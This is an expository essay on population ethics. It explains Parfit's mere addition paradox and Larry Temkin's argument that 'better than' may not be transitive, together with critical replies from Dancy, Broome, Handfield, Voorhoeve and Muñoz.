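# Larry Temkin's rejection of transitivity as a reply to the mere addition paradox

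## The mere addition paradox and the work transitivity does in it

The mere addition paradox is a problem in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The British philosopher Derek Parfit introduced it in *Future Generations* (1982) and discussed it at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It consists of three judgements about three imaginary populations. Each judgement is hard to give up, but the three contradict one another if "better than" is transitive. Repeated over a long series of populations, similar reasoning leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. People who want to avoid that conclusion usually reject one of the judgements. In 1987 the American philosopher Larry Temkin argued instead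 that "better than" might not be transitive.

Transitivity of "better than" is the principle that when one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, calls it an axiom and states it for "better all things considered", which is what "better" means from here on. This is a judgment made after weighing every respect in which two outcomes differ. An outcome can be better for equality and worse for total happiness without paradox. A paradox can arise only when someone has to judge which outcome is better overall.

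### Three populations

| Outcome | Who lives, and at what level | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 billion at 100, and 10 billion others at 40 | 1,400 billion | 70 |
| B | the same 20 billion people as in A+, all at 80 | 1,600 billion | 80 |

The levels measure how well a person's whole life goes, and zero is the point where a life stops being worth living, so someone at 40 has a life well worth having. Parfit himself put B at about four-fifths of A's level. The exact figures are for convenience. He doubted that real comparisons of this kind could be precise, and that doubt matters below.

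Population B has twice as many people as population A, and everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, pictured the difference as worse housing, overcrowded schools, more pollution and less unspoilt countryside. He expected most people to judge B worse than A, on the grounds that when ten billion people already live very good lives, doubling the number does not make up for everyone's being worse off.

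The total view, a well-known theory, disagrees. It holds that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total well-being. Greaves's survey of the field, *Population axiology*, writes an outcome's value as the number of people multiplied by their average well-being, so B is better, by 1,600 billion to 1,000 billion. But the total view also directly entails the Repugnant Conclusion, since enough lives at level 1 will exceed any total. Parfit asked his readers to imagine such lives as painless and drab, with nothing good in them but muzak and potatoes. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) wrote that most people believe no number of these lives would be better than the existence of many people with very good lives, and that they can understand this belief without being able to picture the numbers. He took it as a strong ground for rejecting the total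 view. Rejecting that view is not enough, however, because the two remaining judgements cause trouble without it.

A+ differs from A by what Parfit called mere addition. A+ contains extra people whose lives are worth living, who affect nobody else, and whose existence involves no social injustice. Parfit illustrated this with the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In A+, one group lives in Europe, Asia and Africa and a worse-off group lives in the Americas, which are empty in A. He thought most people could not honestly say it would have been better if the people in the Americas had never lived, and so would judge that A+ is not worse than A. Even someone who sees no value in creating happy people can accept that judgment.

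There are two obvious objections to A+. The first is that the average falls from 100 to 70, but Parfit argued that the average cannot be what matters, because then the case for having a child today would depend partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The second is that A+ contains inequality. In 1984 Parfit replied that inequality does not make an outcome worse when it comes about through mere addition. He partly retracted this in *Acts and Outcomes*, a reply to David Boonin-Vail, conceding that the badness of the inequality could not depend on how it arose. The judgement about A+ is a little less comfortable as a result, but it survives, because one can grant that the inequality is a bad feature and still find it incredible that it is so bad that it would be better if those ten billion good lives were never lived.

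That leaves A+ and B, which contain the same people, so ordinary moral principles apply. In going from A+ to B, ten billion people lose 20 each and ten billion worse-off people gain 40 each. The total and the average both rise, the inequality disappears, and the worst-off end up twice as well off, so B is better than A+. Parfit argued that anyone who denies this must hold that a loss to the best-off matters more than a larger gain to equally many people below them, which he called the Elitist View. Greaves describes a theory with this feature, devised by the philosopher Sider, which gives more weight to the well-being of better-off people. If Jim is at 100 and Bob at 20, the theory implies that bringing both to 60 makes things worse. Sider offered it only to show that such a theory was possible.

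### The contradiction

Written out, the argument is short:

1. A is better than B. (judgement)
2. B is better than A+. (judgement)
3. So A is better than A+. (from 1 and 2, by transitivity)
4. A is not better than A+. (judgement)

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, and the argument uses transitivity only at line 3. Without transitivity, it is formally consistent for A to be better than B, and B better than A+, while A is no better than A+. *The Mere Addition Paradox* formalizes the argument in the proof assistant Isabelle, where an automated prover found the same contradiction, given transitivity.

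Parfit treated the step as beyond dispute. Ann cannot be taller than Bob if she is shorter than someone who is not taller than Bob, and he thought "better" worked in the same way. He also could not resolve the conflict by weighing equality against total well-being, because each of the three judgements already takes everything relevant into account. He therefore had to reject one of them, and he found the two about A+ harder to deny than the belief that B is worse than A.

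Some readers suspect that the seemingly harmless addition of extra people was in fact bad for the original people, who have each lost 20 by the time B arrives. Parfit answered with a case set in the past, in which A+ was the actual state of the world in the ninth century and never turned into B. In that case the extra people harmed nobody, and one can still ask whether A would have been better and whether a change to B would have been an improvement.

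A subtler objection is that A+ is worse than A only if B was also possible. Parfit accepted this kind of reasoning about choices. If you can save a stranger from losing an arm at great cost to yourself, doing so is admirable but not morally required. If you could also save both the stranger's arms at the same cost, saving only one would be wrong, while doing nothing would still be permissible. The ranking of two choices can therefore depend on what other options are available. But Parfit denied that this is true of outcomes. He argued that whether A would have been better than A+ cannot depend on whether some third outcome that never happens could have happened. Temkin later questioned a similar assumption.

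### Why B is only "not worse" than A

If the two judgements about A+ are right, and "better than" is transitive, then B is not worse than A. The stronger conclusion that B is better than A would follow if we also assumed that, for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal. A+, being not worse than A, would then be at least as good as A, so B, which is better than A+, would also be better than A.

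Parfit rejected that condition, using the example of a literary prize with three candidates, a Novelist and two Poets. The judges think that neither the Novelist nor the First Poet is worse than the other, and that the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. If the Novelist and the First Poet were exactly equal, the Second Poet would have to be better than the Novelist. But comparisons between novelists and poets are too rough for a slight difference to decide them, so the judges can sensibly say that neither the Second Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The First Poet is then not worse than the Novelist, and the Novelist is not worse than the Second Poet, yet the First Poet is worse than the Second. So "not worse than" is not transitive. Decades later, in *Responses*, Parfit (2017) still distinguished it from "at least as good as", which is transitive.

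Populations may be like this too, even when each person's level has a number attached. If the extra people in A+ are raised from 40 to 45, the result is plainly better than A+, but it may still be merely not worse than A. In the longer argument, let C be 40 billion people at 64, which stands to B as B stands to A. C is not worse than B, and B is not worse than A, but C may still be worse than A. Someone who has given up the belief that B is worse than A can therefore stop at that concession, well short of the Repugnant Conclusion, and still accept transitivity.

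### A version in which everyone gains

A small change to the numbers makes this escape much harder. Suppose that in an improved A+ the original people are at 101 instead of 100, and the ten billion others are still at 40. The total is now 1,410 billion and the average 70.5. Everyone who lives in A is better off in the improved A+, and the only other difference is that more people have lives worth living. Parfit defended a comparison of this kind by supposing that the larger population actually exists. If A had come about instead, ten billion people with good lives would never have existed, and everyone else would have had a slightly poorer life. He found it very hard to deny that this would have been a worse outcome.

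B remains better than the improved A+, since ten billion people lose 21 each and ten billion gain 40. The argument now runs:

1. The improved A+ is better than A. (judgement)
2. B is better than the improved A+. (judgement)
3. So B is better than A. (from 1 and 2, by transitivity)

The argument no longer relies on "not worse than". An opponent could still say that the improved A+ is only roughly comparable with A, but would have to say so even though the change benefits everyone who exists in both outcomes.

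Parfit built several arguments on this pattern. The Second Paradox, published in 1986, begins with two groups on two planets and compares them with a future in which humans have colonised thousands of planets. In that future, both original groups are better off, at level 105, and a vast number of additional groups live at 45. The best-off then repeatedly lose a little while an equally large group gains a great deal. Robert Adams and Temkin both objected that Parfit was relying on how particular people fare, which he elsewhere told his readers to ignore. Parfit agreed that his argument could not essentially rely on this consideration, but replied that the judgement was exceptionally hard to deny in this version. His reply is a fair report of how the case strikes most readers, but it leaves open why, and whether the same consideration bears on the comparison between A and B.

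### From A to Z

The two steps can be repeated. Each round begins with everyone at the same level. The first step raises everyone by one per cent and adds an equal number of people at two-fifths of the starting level. The second brings everybody to four-fifths of the starting level. Each round therefore doubles the population, lowers the level by a fifth and increases the total by 60 per cent.

One round gives B, 20 billion people at 80, and a second gives C. After ten rounds there are about 10,000 billion people at just under 11. After 21 rounds there are about 21 million billion people at 0.92, which can serve as Z. Total wellbeing is then more than 19,000 times the total in A. The steps near the end are like the earlier ones. In the last levelling step, the better-off fall from about 1.16 to 0.92, and an equal number of people rise from 0.46 to 0.92.

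The series contains 42 comparisons, each a strict improvement, and joining them into the claim that Z is better than A takes 41 applications of transitivity. In *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, Rendall repeats the original steps a further twenty-four times after B and concludes that Z seems to be the best of these worlds if "better than" is transitive. The argument does not assume the total view, so even someone who rejected that view because of the Repugnant Conclusion is led to that conclusion.

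Parfit thought it was a mistake to compare the mere addition paradox to the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which taking away one grain never seems to matter and yet eventually there is no heap. The heap puzzle depends on steps that supposedly make no difference, but every step in the mere addition paradox makes things better.

Parfit's own tentative reply in 1986 was to resist one of the levelling steps because it destroys some of the best things in life. Perhaps Mozart's music disappears in one step and Haydn's in the next, and perhaps no benefit to the worse-off makes up for the loss of Mozart. But Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other music is nearly as good as Haydn, and it is hard to see why the best should outweigh any amount of what is nearly as good. Parfit admitted that the view at times seemed crazy to him, but he offered it because he could see no other way to avoid the paradox.

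There are four main responses to the paradox. One can accept that Z is better than A, as Michael Huemer does in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008). One can say that adding the extra people makes things worse, which the average view implies, and which critical-level theories imply when the extra lives fall below the level a life must reach to improve the world. One can deny that B is better than A+, and accept the Elitist View or the ranking of Mozart above everything else. Or one can keep all the judgements and deny that "better than" is transitive. Temkin examined this last possibility, first as a conclusion that Parfit's cases seemed to support, and later, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), as one of several options that all have drawbacks and among which people have to choose.

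## Temkin's argument that what counts depends on the comparison

Dropping transitivity removes the contradiction between Parfit's three judgements. Temkin (1987), in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox*, also argued that transitivity could fail because the considerations that matter may depend on which two outcomes are being compared.

### Scores and comparisons

A natural view, which Temkin calls the Internal Aspects View, is that how good an outcome is depends only on features of that outcome, such as how much well-being it contains and how equal, just and free it is. We assess an outcome by giving each feature its due weight, though the weighing can be complicated and the answer imprecise. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin allows that an outcome might have 1,013 units of goodness, or somewhere between 1,003 and 1,023. Either way the outcome gets a score, and the better of two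 outcomes is the one with the higher score. Since "higher than" is transitive for numbers, "better than" is transitive too. It also follows that two equally good outcomes must compare in the same way with any third.

This guarantee of transitivity depends on the scores being numbers. Persson argued in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of “Better/Worse than”* that transitivity could fail even on the Internal Aspects View, but he rejected numerical models of goodness. Temkin (2014) pointed out in *Reply to Persson* that his own version of the view represents goodness by a number or a range of numbers.

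The alternative is the Essentially Comparative View, on which the factors that count in judging an outcome, and how much they count, can depend on what it is compared with. Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, gives an example where this seems sensible. The explorer Wilfred Thesiger crossed the Empty Quarter of Arabia by camel, and was glad that no car could have made the journey, because if one could have, his crossing would have been a stunt. It would have been just as hard, but its value depended partly on there being no easier way.

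An artificial relation from Handfield's *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* shows how a cycle can arise when the relevant factor changes between comparisons. One person is "more ertnog" than another if the first is at least two inches taller, or if their heights differ by less than two inches and the first is heavier. Suppose Ann is 70 inches tall and weighs 180 pounds, Bob is 71 inches and 170 pounds, and Carl is 72 inches and 160 pounds. Ann is more ertnog than Bob, and Bob is more ertnog than Carl, because weight decides both comparisons. But Carl is more ertnog than Ann because he is two inches taller, even though nobody's height or weight has changed. Temkin suggests that "better" may behave like this.

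### The three comparisons

A has ten billion people at welfare level 100, A+ adds ten billion others at 40, and B puts all twenty billion at 80. We assume that the original ten billion exist in all three outcomes, and that in each comparison only the two outcomes being compared are available.

A+ contains inequality, and its worst-off people are at 40, whereas everyone in A is at 100. Temkin accepted in 1987 that it is usually regrettable when the worst-off fare worse, but he made an exception for mere addition. The people at 40 would not exist in A, so they are not worse off than they could have been, and the original people are at 100 either way. Therefore, neither the inequality nor the low level of the worst-off counts against A+, and A is not better than A+.

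The same people live in A+ and B, so in this comparison the gap between 100 and 40 in A+ is an ordinary inequality that B would remove. B is better than A+ in equality, the position of the worst-off and total well-being.

The original people's well-being is 100 in A and 80 in B. B's total is 600 billion higher because it has ten billion more people. In a 1997 essay that Dancy examines, Temkin set out a view of well-being on which A is better, because adding people cannot by itself make up for a loss to existing people. The view draws on Jan Narveson's idea that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people.

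| Factor | A and A+ | A+ and B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality and low worst-off level in A+ | does not count | counts against A+ | does not arise |
| Well-being of the other ten billion | does not count | counts for B | does not count |
| Original ten billion | unaffected | lose 20 each in B | lose 20 each in B |
| Verdict | A is not better | B is better | A is better |

A little algebra shows why something has to change between comparisons. Suppose for simplicity that the considerations just add up. Let *e* be the badness of A+'s inequality and of the low level of its worst-off, *L* the badness of the original people's losing 20 each, and *v*(40) and *v*(80) the value of the other ten billion people's living at those levels. If these values stay fixed, the three judgements are:

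- A is not better than A+: *v*(40) ≥ *e*
- B is better than A+: *v*(80) − *v*(40) + *e* > *L*
- A is better than B: *L* > *v*(80)

The last two conditions together imply that *e* > *v*(40), which contradicts the first. On Temkin's account, *e* counts only when A+ is compared with B, and the other ten billion people's well-being counts only when they exist in both outcomes. The first condition then becomes 0 ≥ 0, the second stays the same, and the third becomes *L* > 0, so all three can be true.

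The cycle depends on the change in *e*. If the inequality counted against A+ in both comparisons, while the extra lives still counted for nothing in the comparison with A, A would be better than A+. The order would be A, B, A+, with no cycle, and Dancy notes that this would resolve the paradox. Temkin argued that applying the Internal Aspects View throughout would avoid the paradox, because Parfit's defence of A+ relied on a comparative view of equality.

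Temkin therefore needed a reason in his 1987 argument to ignore A+'s inequality when the alternative is A. He appealed to what he called the Person-Affecting Principle, roughly that one outcome is worse than another only if it affects people for the worse. A+ affects nobody for the worse compared with A, so by this principle its inequality does not make it worse than A.

### The Narrow Person-Affecting View

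On this approach, it matters who the people are. Horta (2014), in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, illustrates this by dividing the population of A in half. In the usual A+, both halves stay at 100 and everyone at 40 is new. Suppose instead that one half falls to 40 and new people take their places at 100. Each level still has ten billion people, but five billion of the original people have lost 60 each. Someone who cares about how particular people fare can say that this version is worse than A, though the usual A+ is not. Anyone who considers only how many people are at each level has to judge the two versions alike.

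Temkin's later and more careful principle is the Narrow Person-Affecting View, which judges outcomes by how particular people fare compared with how those same people would fare in the available alternatives. It has two parts:

1. People who exist whatever we choose should be as well off as possible.
2. People whose existence depends on our choice should be ignored, except that we should avoid harming them. Such a person is harmed only if they would be better off in another available outcome, and the size of the harm is how far they fall short of the best level they could have had.

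Parfit had used the same name for a somewhat different view in 1984, and he later agreed with Temkin that the new version was more plausible.

In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin imagines ten billion people, group A, who could settle a second planet with another ten billion, group C. Everyone in both groups would have a life well worth living.

| Outcome | Group A | Group C | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
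| I | 1,000 | do not exist | 10,000 billion | 1,000 |
| IV | 1,100 | 800 | 19,000 billion | 950 |
| V | 800 | 1,100 | 19,000 billion | 950 |

IV is better than I, because group A gains 100 each and group C, who would not exist in I, are not harmed. I is better than V, because group A would lose 200 each in V, and adding happy people does not make up for that. If "better than" is transitive, IV must be better than V. But both groups exist in both IV and V, so their interests count equally when those two are compared. Group A is 300 better off in IV and group C is 300 better off in V, so IV and V are equally good.

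The total view ranks both IV and V above I, and the average view ranks both below it. Both views rank IV and V as equally good, because the two differ only in who is at which level.

Temkin adds an outcome VI that is like V except that a different group, D, replaces group C. He judges that V and VI are equally good, as are IV and V. But IV is better than VI, because group A is 300 worse off in VI and the members of group D, who do not exist in IV, do not make up for that loss. So "equally as good as" is not transitive either.

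This example is stronger than the original argument in one respect, because IV and V are equally unequal and so the importance of inequality does not have to change between comparisons. The verdicts could hold even if inequality always made an outcome somewhat worse, as long as group A's gain in IV was large enough to outweigh it.

### Does the principle apply where Temkin needs it?

The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued in 1999 that the Person-Affecting Principle, though plausible, fails in the very situations where Temkin's argument depends on it. Temkin replied the same year that Norcross's arguments left his claims mostly intact, and again drew on the idea that different factors can be relevant to different comparisons. That idea allows a principle to apply to some pairs and not others, but it does not show that the Person-Affecting Principle applies to A and A+, which was the point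 in dispute.

The Non-Identity Problem is a well-known reason to doubt such principles. Who gets born depends on when people conceive children and with whom, and a large change in policy alters both. Suppose that depleting natural resources would raise everyone alive today from 1,000 to 1,010, and that the people born two centuries from now would be at 400. If we conserved them, different people would be born, at 900. The people at 400 have lives worth living and would not have existed under conservation, so depletion is not worse for them. Since it is better for everyone alive today, the Narrow Person-Affecting View implies that depletion is better, which is very hard to believe.

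Parfit concluded that what is good or bad for the people our acts affect could not entirely explain the part of morality concerned with well-being. He thought such an explanation failed just as clearly for judging acts as for judging outcomes. Temkin concedes that the Narrow Person-Affecting View is implausible in non-identity cases and many others, but holds that it remains relevant to many kinds of comparison, including those between I, IV and V.

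This position is reasonable as far as it goes. Parfit objects to the claim that only effects on particular people matter, and such effects could still matter alongside other things. But the concession damages the 1987 argument more than it damages the later example. To rule out the inequality in A+ altogether, Temkin needs the strong claim that nothing can make an outcome worse unless it is worse for someone. To rank I above V, he needs only the weaker claim that group A's loss outweighs the value of adding group C.

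The principle also cannot fully explain why B seems worse than A. Temkin acknowledged that if A and B had no people in common, a person-affecting view would give no reason to prefer either. Yet Parfit's description of B, with its crowding and pollution, would make many people prefer A whether or not the same people lived in both. Presumably they would prefer A because life there is so much better, regardless of who lives it.

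Temkin's best evidence that identities sometimes matter is a case with infinitely many people, living one after another, whose lives are all worse than nothing. In one outcome their levels are −1, −2, −3 and so on. In the other they are −11, −12, −13 and so on. If we compare the outcomes place by place, the first is always better by 10. But suppose that everyone in the second outcome would also exist in the first, twenty places later. Each of them would then be 10 worse off in the first outcome. The person at −11, for example, would be at −21. The first outcome would also contain twenty additional miserable people. Temkin finds it clear that the second outcome is now better, and it is hard to disagree. With a finite number of people, though, the total view would also rank the second outcome higher, since the first would contain more suffering. So the case shows that identities can matter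 when totals don't help, but the comparison between I and V requires more than that.

### How an outcome arose and what it is compared with

Dancy points out that Temkin's discussion runs two ideas together. One is that inequality may be harmless because of its origin, in this case mere addition. The other is that it may be harmless because of the alternative, in this case A. The two are easy to confuse because the paradox describes A+ as what we get by adding people to A. Parfit's retreat from the claim that the badness of A+'s inequality could depend on its origin seems to further weaken Temkin's argument, but it bears directly only on the first idea.

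Only the idea about alternatives threatens transitivity. If A+ came about by mere addition, that remains part of its history when we compare it with B, so its inequality would be harmless in that comparison too. A+ could then have a fixed score. In the algebra above, *e* would be zero throughout, and the three judgements would still contradict one another.

Dancy also considers G. E. Moore's view that something bad can improve the whole it belongs to. If a crime has a value of −5 and the pain of punishment another −5, but their combination adds 6, the whole comes to −4. That is less bad than the crime alone, but the score is still fixed, whatever the whole is compared with. Parfit could therefore have held either of these views about inequality and kept transitivity. The claim he withdrew was about the origins of inequality, so it doesn't supply the claim about alternatives that Temkin needs.

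In 2007, Michael Weber attacked the claim about alternatives, arguing that equality is not comparative and that this argument for intransitivity therefore fails. He suggested that discrimination can make a situation more objectionable even when it is worse for nobody. This example does not apply to A+ as it stands, because Parfit's definition of mere addition excludes injustice. But if a harmless injustice can make an outcome worse, it is unclear why a harmless inequality could not. The inequality would then count against A+ whatever the alternative was. A defender of A+ could reply that ten billion good lives outweigh the inequality, but would have to explain why those same people's lives, at twice the level, do not outweigh the original people's loss in B.

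Dancy's remaining objections concern the person-affecting view itself. He reads Narveson as caring about rises and falls in people's happiness over time. Each outcome can then have a score based on its own history. Applied to Temkin's example, with I as the starting point, group A rises by 100 in IV and falls by 200 in V, while group C simply come into existence at their level. IV is then better than I, I is better than V, and IV is better than V, in keeping with transitivity. But group C's 300 points do not count in the choice between IV and V, even though group C will exist either way. Temkin's version avoids this problem. It also does not need I to be the starting point, although he describes it that way, because whose gains and losses count depends only on who exists in the available outcomes.

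Temkin had also argued that principles of limited scope are enough to produce a cycle. Dancy illustrates the argument with six principles, the last of which does not apply to one of the three outcomes. Call the outcomes P, Q and R:

| Outcome | Principles 1–5 | Principle 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | −2 | 7 |
| Q | 6 | does not apply | 6, if scored as 0 |
| R | 2 | 10 | 12 |

If the sixth principle is used only to compare P with R, then P beats Q by 9 to 6, Q beats R by 6 to 2, and R beats P by 12 to 7. Dancy's solution is to give Q a zero on the sixth principle. Someone's marital infidelities can count against them even when we compare them with a person who never married. Giving Q a zero restores transitivity but reverses a verdict, since R now beats Q by 12 to 6. Dancy has shown that limited scope does not force us to accept a cycle. But whether the reversed verdict is right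 has to be argued case by case, and in the mere addition paradox each verdict we might reverse is hard to give up.

Other critics have looked for a better person-affecting principle. Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, argues that all of Temkin's formulations have serious problems, and proposes an alternative meant to keep their spirit. Horta suggests giving priority to the people who actually exist, to those who will exist first, or to those whose identities are already settled. On such principles, we cannot rank two outcomes until we know, for example, which of them is actual. Horta argues that if this extra fact is part of the outcome, then the outcomes differ from one comparison to the next. If it is separate, we are no longer ranking the outcomes alone. He thinks the Internal Aspects View survives either way.

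Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, answers that these principles are essentially comparative in his sense, but he agrees that they may bear on what we ought to do without settling which outcome is better. His example is much like IV and V. If group A already exists at 1,000, moving to IV is an improvement and moving to V is not. If group C already existed at 1,000 instead, the reverse would be true. This reasoning cannot show that IV is in itself better than V, because it would also show that V is in itself better than IV.

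## Whether "better than" can fail to be transitive

Temkin assumes that A could be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Many philosophers deny this, and some think the meaning of "better" alone rules it out.

### The argument from meaning

John Broome, a leading defender of this view, calls transitivity "a fact of logic" in *Goodness is reducible to betterness* (1993), because he thinks that the comparative of any property is transitive. If one river is wider than a second, and the second is wider than a third, we know without measuring that the first is wider than the third. "Better" is the comparative of "good", so on his view it must be transitive too. Anyone who says that A is better than B, and B is better than A+, but A is no better than A+, has then contradicted themselves, whatever the populations are like.

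Temkin traces the appeal of transitivity to the idea that each outcome has a score. Broome doesn't need that idea, because he holds that there is nothing more to goodness than betterness. If you knew, for every pair of things, which, if either, was better, you would know everything about how good things are. Any scores come from this ordering of things as better or worse.

In *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, Temkin grants Broome that people can use "better" for a relation that is transitive by definition. But he thinks another common use matters more. In this "reason-involving" sense, x is better than y if, from an impartial point of view, there is most reason to rank x as more desirable than y, given everything relevant to comparing those two. Whether this relation is transitive depends on how value is structured. It may not be transitive if different factors are relevant to different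 comparisons, and we can't determine whether they are from the meaning of "better".

Broome could respond that "more desirable than" is a comparative too. Suppose there is most reason to rank A above B and B above A+, but not to rank A above A+. If "more desirable than" is necessarily transitive, these rankings can't all be correct, however good the reasons for each. Similarly, in a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, there is strong reason to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but one of them will win. This response is coherent, but it leaves Parfit's original problem unsolved. It implies that one of the three rankings is mistaken but not which one, so it doesn't help anyone decide between A, A+ and B.

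### Keeping the options fixed

Temkin compares A with A+ when B is unavailable, and A+ with B when A is unavailable. Several critics argue that the cycle appears only because we move between these choices.

Parfit argued along these lines in his reply to Boonin-Vail, who had constructed a similar paradox about choices and thought that solving it meant denying the transitivity of "is a better choice than". Parfit distinguished "better than" from "is a better choice than, relative to a set of alternatives", and thought both relations were transitive. The second relation can change when a new option appears, as in his case of the stranger's arms. Another of his examples is closer to the mere addition paradox. If a woman's only options are to have a child with a mild disability or no child, neither choice is worse, but having the child with the disability becomes the worse choice if she could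 have the same child without it.

The ten billion people at 40 in A+ are in a similar position once B is available, since they would be at 80 in B. But Parfit didn't think this solved the original paradox, which is about outcomes. If B were a better outcome than A, he couldn't see why it would be wrong to bring B about, since no moral rule forbids having more than two children.

Handfield applies the idea to outcomes themselves. He treats betterness as relative to an option set, the set of all outcomes available in a given choice. Transitivity then means that, for any option set *q*, if x is better than y given *q*, and y is better than z given *q*, then x is better than z given *q*. Temkin's verdicts don't violate this, because each is relative to a different option set. They count against what Handfield calls super-transitivity, a stronger principle that lets us carry conclusions from one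 option set to another.

The following calculation illustrates the point, though none of these philosophers gives it. Suppose that, in the spirit of Temkin's Narrow Person-Affecting View, we rank outcomes by how far the people who exist in them fall short of the best level open to them. The smaller the total shortfall, the better the outcome.

| Available outcomes | Shortfall in A | Shortfall in A+ | Shortfall in B | Ranking |
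|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | 0 | 0 | not available | equally good |
| A+ and B | not available | 400 billion | 200 billion | B is better |
| A and B | 0 | not available | 200 billion | A is better |
| All three | 0 | 400 billion | 200 billion | A, then B, then A+ |

In the last three rows, ten billion people in A+ each fall 40 short of their level in B, or ten billion people in B each fall 20 short of their best level, or both. The three pairwise comparisons reproduce Temkin's verdicts, but there is no cycle when all three outcomes are available. The comparison between A and A+ changes, since they are equally good only if B is impossible.

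Adding a third option can reverse which of two outcomes is better. In the improved A+, the original people are at 101. If the only alternative is A, the improved A+ is better, because everyone in A falls short by 1. If B is also available, the total shortfall is 10 billion in A, 210 billion in B and 400 billion in the improved A+, so A is better. Handfield warned that a view like Temkin's might well lead to such reversals, though Temkin had not said how the outcomes compare when all three are available. Handfield considers these reversals much less damaging than a cycle within one option set.

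They are still hard to accept. Parfit had denied that the comparison between A and A+ could depend on whether a third outcome, which never happens, was possible. If historians living in A+ discovered that B was once possible, they should conclude, on the shortfall ranking, that it would have been better if half the population had never existed. If the discovery turned out to be a mistake, they should take this back.

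### Describing outcomes more finely

Voorhoeve's *Vaulting Intuition* (2013) keeps transitivity by including facts about the alternatives in the description of an outcome. In his example, we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose a person's claim to help is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The very slight impairments might then be relevant when the alternative is to prevent the considerable ones, but not when someone's life is at stake. Comparing two options at a time, we should then help the billions rather than the 10,000, the 10,000 rather than the one, and the one rather than the billions.

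Voorhoeve argues that the cycle is only apparent, because "helping the billions" describes two different outcomes, one in which their claims are relevant and one in which they are not. The resulting four outcomes have a transitive order, from best to worst: helping the billions when their claims are relevant, helping the 10,000, saving the one, and helping the billions when their claims are irrelevant.

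Temkin answers that transitivity then "fails to apply" to the alternatives we originally wanted to compare. It also loses much of its use. Someone choosing between seven cars can compare two at a time, discard the worse one, and find the best after six comparisons. This procedure is reliable only if no discarded car is better than the one we end up with, and we can't be sure of that if each car's merits depend on the alternatives.

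Voorhoeve replies that transitivity does apply to the more finely described outcomes. It implies, for example, that helping the billions is better when their claims are relevant than when they are not, although nobody could face that choice. Comparing options in pairs still works, as long as we first work out which claims are relevant given all the options. He thinks transitivity matters mainly because it guarantees at least one option that isn't worse than any other, and that Temkin exaggerates the inconvenience.

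If every change in the alternatives produced a new outcome, transitivity would be trivial, because no set of pairwise verdicts could violate it. Voorhoeve avoids this by distinguishing outcomes only by features that the moral view in question treats as grounds for choice. Handfield objects that the finer descriptions beg the question against the Essentially Comparative View, because they turn facts about the alternatives into facts about the outcome. His own version leaves the outcomes as they are and makes the relation between them depend on the option set.

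Whichever version we choose, the long argument from A to Z fails if each of its 42 comparisons holds only when the two outcomes compared are the only ones available. Temkin's critics can therefore block the argument in much the way he does and still hold that "better than" is transitive within any one choice.

### Cycles from fixed scores

Betterness can therefore depend on the alternatives without forming a cycle. A cycle doesn't require such dependence either, since Handfield's relation "more ertnog than" produces one even though it depends only on the heights and weights of the two people compared.

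Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that Temkin's explanation of transitivity is incomplete. Fixed scores guarantee transitivity if each score is a single number, but a score could have several parts. He adapts Condorcet's voting paradox. Alan likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries. Betty's order is bananas, cherries, apples, and Chico's is cherries, apples, bananas. Apples beat bananas by two votes to one, bananas beat cherries by the same margin, and cherries beat apples by the same margin.

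Now treat how good a snack is for each person as a separate dimension of value, and suppose that one snack is better than another if it is better on most dimensions. Each snack has a fixed list of three numbers, but "better than" runs in a circle. A set of dice in Temkin's 1987 article has a similar structure:

- The red die has faces 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2.
- The white die has faces 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2.
- The blue die has faces 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3.

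Of the 36 ways two dice can land, red beats white in 18 and loses in 15, white beats blue in 14 and loses in 13, and blue beats red in 18 and loses in 15.

Muñoz doesn't endorse majority rule, which is a poor theory of value because it lets two trivial advantages outweigh an enormous one. His more plausible example has 100 populations, each ten times as large as the one before, with average well-being falling gradually from 100 to 1. The rule is that the population with the higher total is better, unless the averages differ by at least 99, in which case the one with the higher average is better. The hundredth population is then better than the fiftieth, and the fiftieth is better than the first, but the first is better than the hundredth, even though each population's average and total stay the same from one comparison to the next.

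Muñoz treats person-affecting principles similarly, by giving each outcome one number per person and leaving a gap for anyone who doesn't exist. The method also works for Parfit's populations with one number per group, so that A is (100, –), A+ is (100, 40) and B is (80, 80). If we ignore any group missing from either outcome and add up the remaining differences, A and A+ tie, B beats A+ by 20, and A beats B by 20. Parfit's three judgements all follow, and each outcome keeps the same list in every comparison.

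One could object that this is the Essentially Comparative View in different notation, since whether a group's well-being counts still depends on the other outcome. Muñoz admits he may be wrong to see a real difference. He prefers the fixed lists because an outcome that is good for Betty is good in that respect whatever we compare it with. Even if the difference is only notational, his examples make transitivity harder to defend. Someone who holds that values never change between comparisons still has to explain why the things that make an outcome good must combine into a single number, or at least a transitive ranking.

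### Torture and mosquito bites

The philosopher Stuart Rachels developed a different challenge, known as a spectrum argument, in 1993 after reading Temkin's original article. It uses a series of small trade-offs that each seem right but together lead to an absurd conclusion. Temkin considered it the strongest argument yet against transitivity. It can involve a single person, so it doesn't depend on any view about equality or about creating people.

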